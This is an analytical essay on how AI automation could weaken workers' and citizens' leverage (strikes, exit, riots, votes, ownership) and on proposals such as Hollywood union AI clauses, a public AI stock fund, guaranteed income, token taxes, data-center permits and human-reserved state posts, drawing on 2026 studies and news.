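By late 2026 AI had probably slowed hiring in some American occupations, but employers still needed most workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 percent, than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate say that employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off, and warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

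Other studies also find a lack of layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, because people there take longer to find a new job. But AI is not the only cause of slower hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute roughly half of the decline in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations.

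Young people seem to be the most affected. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a link between exposure to AI and falling employment only among younger workers, and thinks the effect on overall unemployment has been slight. The evidence is mixed even for the young. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

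The evidence suggests that AI has had a modest effect so far, mostly on people starting office careers. Politically, this resembles the decline of hand spinning more than the closure of a factory. People whom firms never hire have no employer to strike against and no coworkers to organize, and official counts of displaced workers leave them out. Azar and colleagues' evidence on wages in exposed occupations suggests that workers' bargaining power may also fall before employment does.

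*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current forecasts differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable to AI.

### Strikes

A strike works only while employers cannot replace the strikers quickly. AI could make strikes ineffective in one occupation after another, long before most jobs disappear. A company can run more copies of a program as soon as it has the computers, whereas human replacements need training. Truck drivers, dockworkers and electricians will keep the power to strike effectively until robots can do physical work cheaply.

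New jobs may not restore workers' bargaining power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an online essay, assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, such as therapist, fitness instructor or personal chef. Even if everyone had work, a strike by personal chefs would not stop anything that a government needs. France already gets about 80 percent of its output from services, and the essay argues that French office workers benefit because a few truck drivers and dockworkers can paralyze the country.

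That argument underrates the influence of some service workers. In 2018, teachers in West Virginia closed the state's public schools for nine days and won a 5 percent raise. But a school strike hurts partly because parents have to stay home from work, and it would hurt less if employers no longer needed the parents.

Partial automation can make the remaining workers more powerful. Suppose one unit of a product takes ten tasks of an hour each, and a country has 100 hours of labor and 400 hours of machine time. By hand, workers make 10 units. If machines can do five of the tasks, each unit needs only five hours of labor, and the country makes 20 units. Machine time is plentiful, so its owners can charge almost nothing for it, and workers get nearly all 20 units. With seven tasks automated, workers get about 33.

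If machines can do nine tasks, the country makes 50 units and needs only 50 hours of labor for the last task. The other workers have to compete with machines, so an hour of labor is worth no more than an hour of machine time. Workers get 10 of the 50 units, the same amount as when they did everything by hand.

Wages in this example rise for a long time and then collapse while people still do one task in ten. Kulveit and colleagues show the same pattern in a simplified model. If AI followed this path, workers would be doing unusually well shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power, so few would see a reason to demand protection.

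### Leaving for other work

The biggest difference from earlier mechanization would be that displaced workers had no other work to move to. Mechanization usually reduced the demand for labor in one trade or region while others were growing, so spinners' families in Lancashire could turn to weaving, and cotton pickers could go north to factory jobs. AI could reduce the demand for labor in many trades and countries at the same time.

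A worker's threat to leave works as long as another employer wants them, so it could weaken early, when hiring slows, but it would not disappear until almost no employer was hiring. Governments would also have less reason to admit migrants, whom they have often let in despite public opposition when their countries needed workers.

### Riots

AI in offices and factories would not directly weaken riots, because they don't depend on anyone needing the rioters' labor. People without jobs may even have more time and reason to protest. The government's ability to put down a riot matters more, and it has always depended on people who would follow orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched against the government in Leipzig. The police and soldiers who had gathered to stop them held back, and the regime fell within months.

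Machines that replaced police and soldiers would remove this check. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another online essay, argues that AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance, because a government no longer needs huge numbers of informants and analysts. By 2019, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance. Facial recognition software became about twenty times better at finding matching photographs between 2014 and 2018.

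Von Knebel points out that rebels may also get cheap autonomous weapons, which would give governments a reason to keep making concessions but would also put dangerous weapons in many hands. This is a weak safeguard because governments can usually buy more and better weapons.

### Votes in states that can do without their citizens' money

Displaced workers were a small minority in most earlier cases. If AI displaced half the workforce, they would be one of the largest groups of voters, so AI could make the vote more useful to them at first. This assumes they would turn out and support the same party, which Kurer's research on routine workers gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes governments would keep holding fair elections when they no longer needed voters for anything else.

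The US federal government gets about four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, mostly on wages. A government that taxed a few AI companies might manage with much less tax from its people, as a government that sells oil can. Oil states are therefore the closest existing test of how AI might weaken the influence people have as taxpayers. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy off opponents and pay for larger security forces.

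Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil makes countries less democratic. Comparing oil states with other countries at one time can mislead, since the Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they had oil. They therefore followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and checked whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found no such effect, and in some estimates the countries became slightly more democratic.

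Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, so the early decades are weak evidence about governments with oil money. After governments took over the industry, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democratic. This answer is convincing for dictatorships, but the evidence that oil ends established democracies is much weaker. Norway has remained a democracy, and Venezuela's oil-funded democracy lasted about forty years before an elected government dismantled it.

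This is mildly encouraging for people who can already vote and bad news for those who can't. But oil revenue replaces only taxes. Even the richest oil state still needs people to collect garbage, staff ministries and guard the palace, and AI might do those jobs too.

### Votes in states that no longer need mass armies

Research on armies supports a similar conclusion. Von Knebel cites work showing that most European laws giving everyone the vote passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed millions of willing soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth.

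The United States ended the draft in 1973 and France suspended it around 2000, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Women in most countries also won and kept the vote without being drafted. But some economic concessions linked to mass armies did shrink. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not, and these taxes have fallen sharply since the 1970s. Global competition for investment could also explain that fall, so it is only suggestive evidence that taxes on the rich fell because states no longer needed mass armies.

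### Ownership

AI would make ownership more valuable. If machines did all the work, all income would go to whoever owned them. Farm owners show that property can preserve both income and influence after machines take over the work. But most displaced workers own little, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the stocks that households hold.

Owning property may not preserve power, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with great advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares in today's companies could lose importance in the same way if new companies grew much faster.

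The table gives a rough judgment for each source of influence. It assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper and that robots eventually follow.

| Source of influence | What it needed in the past | What AI could change | How much automation it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Employers could not quickly replace the strikers | Software or robots could do the work | Enough to cover one occupation; workers in ports, transport and power would keep it longest |
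| Riot | Crowds could do damage, and police or soldiers might not stop them | Machines could watch crowds and break them up without human police | Little in civilian jobs, but a lot in the police and army |
| Exit | Another employer or place wanted the worker | Demand could fall in many places at once | Weaker once hiring slows; nearly gone when most jobs are automated |
| Vote | Enough voters on one side, and rules that the losers obeyed | More voters would share an interest, but rulers would need them less | Could grow stronger at first; at risk when the state no longer needs taxes on wages or human police and soldiers |
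| Ownership | Something valuable to own, and courts to protect it | Its value would rise, mostly for people who are already rich | None, though people without property would get nothing from it |

### Less reason to control workers, more reason to fear them

Employers who no longer need workers lose a reason to repress them as well as a reason to make concessions. Samuels and Thomson think this happened to landowners once they had tractors. Similarly, the owner of an automated factory has no reason to stop anybody from quitting. But employers' need for workers could also protect them, as it may have done when lynchings fell in counties the boll weevil had reached.

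Owners may still fear that people without work will take their property. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models this fear. In the model, workers are more likely to revolt successfully when owners earn much more than they do. A government that acts for the owners can tax income to fund public services, which makes revolt less attractive, or it can repress the workers. Redistribution gets more expensive as wages shrink, while repression costs the same share of output however much work machines do.

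This example holds total output at 100 and uses numbers from one of the paper's illustrations. Workers value public services at four times their cost. Repression uses up 65 percent of output, and even then a revolt has a 5 percent chance of success. If a revolt succeeds, the owners lose everything.

| Owners' income before tax | Workers' wages | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
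|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 33 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 31 | 33 |

In the second row, the best tax rate for the owners is 50 percent. That leaves them 50, and their government has a 62 percent chance of surviving, so they can expect 31. If they use repression, they keep 35 after paying for it, and their government has a 95 percent chance of surviving, so they can expect 33.

Owners in this example do better with repression only when they receive about 98 percent of all income, compared with about 40 percent in the United States. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could also make repression cheaper. If its cost fell from 65 to 30 percent of output, owners would do better with repression once they received about 66 percent of income. In this example, the cost of surveillance and weapons matters as much as the number of jobs lost.

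The same reasoning applies to coups. In a fully automated economy, owners would gain by overthrowing a democracy that took more than about 67 percent of their income. If repression cost 30 percent of output, that threshold would fall to about a third.

The paper contains no data, and its historical examples conflict. Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, while American authorities found ways to compensate miners in the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The model also assumes that owners act together, that workers own nothing, and that a democracy has no defense except the owners' reluctance to pay for a coup. Real coups also need soldiers or officials who will carry them out. The model does identify a gap in the hopeful reading of history, since people still had reason to protect property from those who had none after machines removed the planters' reason to hold on to workers.

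### Losing power without being ruined

Some critics think that people could lose influence to AI without becoming worse off. They cite the English aristocrats, who lost most of their political power between 1832 and the First World War. Many of them stayed rich because they owned land that was in demand as the economy grew. The handloom weavers, who had only their labor to sell, lost out to the new economy. The aristocrats are therefore a good precedent for people with property, but most workers displaced by AI would be in the weavers' position unless somebody gave them a share.

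*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes, raises a related objection. People will own the machines, so the income will still go to people, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn for themselves. On this view, AI that does what its owners want would concentrate power among a few people but would not take it from everybody. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it should do little to reassure displaced workers, since the people who kept power would be business executives, government officials and large shareholders.

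### Time to respond

Another argument in the notes is that a gradual loss of power, unlike a sudden coup, leaves time to understand the problem and fix it with AI's help. But time helped earlier displaced workers only when they still had some influence. Handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for nearly thirty years while their earnings collapsed, and Parliament refused them every time. Most people at risk from AI can vote, so they would start from a better position than the weavers did.

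Voters would need to act before they lost the means to do so, and rising wages could make the danger hard to see. It may be too late to act once a democracy has started to become authoritarian. A 2021 study that von Knebel cites found that only about one in five such democracies avoided a breakdown.

### Institutions that outlast their causes

Democratic institutions may also survive the conditions that produced them. Retired people, for example, can't strike and armies don't recruit them, yet in most rich countries they receive large public pensions that politicians rarely dare to cut. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to retire one day. Displaced workers could have similar support if most people expected AI to take their own jobs eventually.

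This example is imperfect because other people still do the work. Workers' taxes pay for the pensions, and a government that cancelled elections would face strikes by people it could not replace. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* concedes that a democracy might continue out of habit after its government stopped needing workers, but calls such a democracy fragile. No country has tested this. Courts and elections have survived the end of conscription and, in Norway, large oil revenues, but always with human judges, police officers and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order.

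## Proposals for keeping human influence when labor is not needed

Habit is weak protection for people whose labor no employer or government needs. Unions, politicians, researchers and AI executives have proposed stronger protections. Most of these would give people money. Fewer would let them withhold something that a government or an AI company wants, which is how earlier groups of workers gained influence.

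### Union contracts that limit AI

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won some of the first union rules on AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). A studio can't require a writer to use AI, must disclose any AI-written material it gives a writer, and can't use such material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The writers' 2026 contract keeps these rules and runs until 1 May 2030, according to their union, the WGA.

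Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. The contract that ended the strike lets performers who strike again withdraw permission for new work by their digital replicas, which are computer copies of their voices or bodies. Without this rule, a company could keep making games during a strike by using copies of the strikers. The rule doesn't cover synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any particular actor.

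Under the 2026 film and television actors' contract, studios may give a synthetic performer a human role only if it brings "significant additional value," and must first notify and bargain with the union, SAG-AFTRA. If they can't agree, the union can seek damages through arbitration, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that these can exceed what a human would have earned. This matters because damages equal to the actor's pay might not deter a studio. Suppose an actor costs $1,000 a day and a synthetic one $100, and the union has an even chance of winning a case. If damages only matched the actor's pay, the studio would expect to spend $600 and would still save money. Damages would have to reach $1,800 to eliminate the expected saving.

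A fixed fee for each use would be simpler because nobody would have to argue about value. Actors called this idea the "Tilly Tax," after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, but the studios defeated it, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

The closest precedents are the printers' terms for the Linotype and the coal and dock agreements of 1950 and 1960, which unions also signed while employers still needed their members. The Hollywood contracts have the same weakness. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the actors can't strike over synthetic performers until 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) acknowledges that the studios proposed the four-year term instead of the usual three. If studios can make popular films without many actors by 2030, the union will have little to threaten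 them with. The contract also binds only the companies that signed it. A new company could sell films full of synthetic actors, much as quarries sold machine-planed stone to Chicago's builders.

### Bargaining while employers are still adopting AI

IPPR, a center-left British think tank, wants workers to gain legal rights before most employers have decided how to use AI. The proposals in its *Strike while AI is hot* include requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult their staff about it, or even negotiate. A levy would also fund an account for each worker to spend on union membership, training or legal help. Workers would keep the account when they changed jobs, which would suit people who move too often to gain influence over any one employer.

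Marty Manley, a former union organizer writing for the conservative think tank American Compass, makes a similar case but expects little from existing unions. They have few members in private companies, and American law at best lets them bargain with one company at a time. A company that accepts limits on AI may lose business to rivals that haven't. Manley prefers wage boards, on which workers, employers and the state set standards for a whole industry. He also wants works councils and seats for workers on company boards.

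Workers have long held board seats in Germany and Scandinavia. Manley cites research finding that these seats increase investment but don't raise pay, which suggests that they give workers information more than power. A German company that automated most of its jobs could also stop owing workers any seats, because employees elect a third of the supervisory board only at companies with more than 500 employees, and half only at those with more than 2,000.

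The main argument for acting early is that AI displaces workers quickly. An essay in The New Republic argues that AI eliminates jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as a group, whereas steelworkers and mill workers shared a workplace and a common opponent. This gets worse when companies stop hiring beginners, because the profession then has fewer members to organize every year.

### Public ownership and who gets the votes

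In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay with half their stock. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote them. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It could pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. That is a little over $1,000 a year for each American, less than a typical full-time worker earns in a week.

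Even this sum is uncertain. The bill bars the fund from selling its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Fast-growing companies rarely pay out close to 5 percent of their value.

Others have suggested smaller stakes. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly raised the idea of leading AI companies giving 5 percent of their stock to public funds. At Sanders's valuations and payout rate, that would pay each American about $100 a year. Donald Trump has also talked of making the public a partner in AI companies.

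A share in a company normally carries a right to part of its profits and a right to vote, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, did so when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the result in the Fortune article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Right to profits? | Votes |
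|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | Together, at most 49.9 percent on most matters |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent on most matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (a single share) | An independent trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

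Suppose a public fund owned half of the A and N shares. It would receive half of any dividends but have only about a quarter of the votes on most matters, and the founders could outvote everyone else combined. The fund's votes could decide something only if most of the founders failed to agree, because the F share then follows the A shares' split. The trust is not a complete check on the founders either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. A law like Sanders's would therefore have to take over votes as well as shares, or the commission could collect money but not stop anything.

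The US government has recently acquired a financial stake in one company and veto power over another. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but got no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president veto plant closures and other decisions. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after officials threatened to use the veto. The golden share has been more useful than the Intel stake to workers who fear displacement, but only because a president chose to use it.

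Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful projects, and told NPR that the heads of AI companies don't sympathize with the idea (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*). Public ownership would give voters more to decide, but it can't replace the vote, because a commission chosen by the president and the Senate would answer to citizens only through elections.

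The commission would also have conflicting aims, because blocking automation that would have raised profits would reduce the public's payments. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill bans bailouts from the fund, but a later Congress could use other money. Norway avoids much of this problem by limiting its oil fund to 10 percent of any one company's voting shares. The fund brings the country income but very little control over the companies, and spending that income well still requires a government that answers to voters.

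### Guaranteed income and who can stop it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, many people will need long-term income support, paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. A guaranteed income would replace wages. While some jobs remained, it would also push up wages by making it easier for workers to quit. Once nobody was hiring, the income would still pay for food and rent but wouldn't help anyone bargain.

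Kulveit and colleagues object that government payments would make recipients dependent on the state. A secret ballot protects recipients who vote against the government, but protesters can be identified. Suppose someone lives on a payment of 100 a month and would give up 10 to join a protest. If officials can identify one protester in twenty and stop that person's payment for a month, the expected loss is 5, so the person joins. If cameras identify everyone, the loss is 100 and the person stays home.

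Britain's paupers lost the vote by accepting relief, and Mississippi officials could use hunger to make displaced cotton workers leave. The legal form of a guaranteed income would determine how easily a government could do something similar to its recipients.

Alaska's oil dividend shows that an ordinary law gives a public payment little protection. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly share since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, which cut each check from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Legislators have argued over the amount nearly every year since, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

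Paying into a scheme protects a person's benefits less than most people think. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, because he had once belonged to the Communist Party, and it stopped his pension even though he had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960, ruling that contributors have no property right to their benefits. Ten years later it required officials to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare. That makes it harder to single out an opponent, but it doesn't stop legislators from cutting everybody's payments.

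Constitutional rights offer stronger protection. In 2019 Germany's constitutional court ruled that officials could generally cut a jobless person's basic benefit by no more than 30 percent for refusing work. But the court left room for exceptions, and in 2024 parliament relied on this to allow total cuts for people who persistently refuse work.

Giving people property instead of payments would make withdrawal harder still, since American governments must compensate owners whose property they take. But owners often sell if they can. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people short of money sold theirs cheaply to investors who ended up controlling the companies. Banning sales would prevent this, but a share would then be worth only what the law lets its holder collect. The safest design would probably combine a constitutional right to payment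 with a fund that legislators can't spend on anything else, though it would still depend on judges and on officials who obey them.

### Taxes on AI use

Most governments get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and spending. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes replacing some of that revenue with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar it charged. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so a country without AI companies could also collect it.

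Cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens for the tax authorities. If the count looked unreliable, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, just as Norway taxes oil at an official price. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet worked out the first two methods, and that companies running their own copies of open models could escape the tax.

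Smaller countries also face American opposition. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union does.

They want governments to pass the tax early, because a state that lived on AI revenue would lose its reason to look after its citizens. As evidence they cite oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, wrongly claiming that most people in both countries live in abject poverty. In 2011, when revolts were spreading through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in extra spending on pay, housing and other benefits without giving up any power. Oil states can afford to be generous, but their citizens can't force them to be.

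A token tax might not avoid this problem. Suppose a citizen earns 100 and spends 20 of it on AI services. A 10 percent tax on that spending brings the government 2, so it has some reason to care whether the citizen prospers. Now suppose the 100 is a government payment. The government still collects 2, but it has to get the other 98 from AI companies or their owners. So a tax on use gives a government a reason to care whether its citizens prosper only as long as they have money of their own.

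The way the tax is collected also matters. Early modern monarchs had to bargain with parliaments partly because the wealth they wanted to tax belonged to many people. A few cloud companies could pay a token tax without the citizens' cooperation, and its yield would depend heavily on those companies staying in business. In his 2004 study of taxation and representation, Ross found that countries became more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return. A small charge hidden in the price of software is unlikely to make people demand more representation.

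Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. That is standard tax advice, but it means a company replacing its accountants with software would pay no tax on that software. The tax is better suited to raising money than to deterring employers from automating.

### Sites, power and permits

AI needs land, electricity and cooling, and local governments often decide whether a data center can have them. Refusing a permit could therefore provide some of the leverage of a strike. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion worth of American data center projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the House of Representatives, have introduced a bill to halt construction nationally until Congress passes safeguards.

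Communities that refuse data centers have less leverage than striking dockworkers, the nearest precedent, because the goods dockworkers hold up have to pass through a port, while a data center can usually be built elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project whose developer wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with water. The site was outside the city limits, so the developer went ahead with the county and the electric company. If nine counties out of ten refuse, the tenth gets the project and the tax revenue, just as cotton merchants could always find another village of weavers. A national rule would work better, unless companies then built abroad.

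Permits also give a county the most influence before a data center is built. Once it is running, the county can still tax it but may come to depend on the money. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else, gets over a third of its general revenue from them. A county in that position would find it hard to threaten to close one.

Another proposal would restore the power to strike to people without jobs. Each automated factory or data center would need regular digital authorization to keep running, and every citizen would hold part of the key. If more than a quarter of citizens withdrew their consent, production would stop. But somebody would have to make the locks, count the withdrawals and stop owners from installing machines without locks, and whoever did that would hold the real power.

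### Judges, police officers and soldiers

Rules could also reserve certain government jobs for people, so that a ruler who gives an illegal order needs somebody to carry it out. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag out lawmakers. The lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. As in Leipzig in 1989, the government had enough weapons but couldn't count on its forces to obey.

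If a rule requires human cooperation to carry out an order, the number of people required matters as much as the requirement itself. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 commanders, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 92 percent. If automation reduces the 50 commanders to 5, the chance falls to 23 percent. These figures are only illustrative because they assume each commander decides independently, while real refusals spread from one person to another. A ruler would also find it much easier to choose five loyal commanders than fifty.

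Posts reserved for people can stop giving them real influence. A judge who approves 400 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, too little time to disagree with many of them. Armies have an extra reason to remove people from decisions, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed requiring AI agents to refuse illegal orders. This could work even in an army with few soldiers, and a machine can't be bribed or frightened. But whoever controls its training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, which no general could do to an army of people. Machine refusal is therefore useful alongside human refusal, but relying on it instead would be risky.

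### What had become law by late 2026

| Proposal | Influence people need to win it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union limits on AI | Strikes | In force by contract in film and television until 2030; a California law also voids some vague contracts for digital replicas |
| Legal rights to a say over AI at work | Votes | German works councils have some; the United States and Britain have no general duty to consult |
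| Public fund holding AI stock | Votes | Congress has not passed Sanders's bill; the government holds stakes in some other technology companies |
| Guaranteed income or capital | Votes | No country pays a guaranteed income because of AI; a 2025 American law gives $1,000 investment accounts to children born from 2025 to 2028 |
| Tax on AI use | Votes | No national token tax; Chicago taxes cloud software at 15 percent |
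| Control of sites and power | Votes, mostly local | Many towns and counties can refuse permits; Congress has not passed the national halt |
| Human posts in the state | Votes, and officials willing to refuse | American law states that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons; no general rule for police or armies |

Every proposal except the union contracts has to become law, so people need the vote to get it. Once enacted, some are easier to undo than others. Legislators can cut a dividend or a tax in one budget, and a president can replace a fund's commissioners over a few years. Constitutional rights, privately owned shares and posts reserved for humans are harder to remove, because the government would have to overcome courts or officials who can still refuse. Of the measures already in law, the children's accounts come closest to ownership, but they hold shares through investment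 funds, and the fund managers vote those shares.
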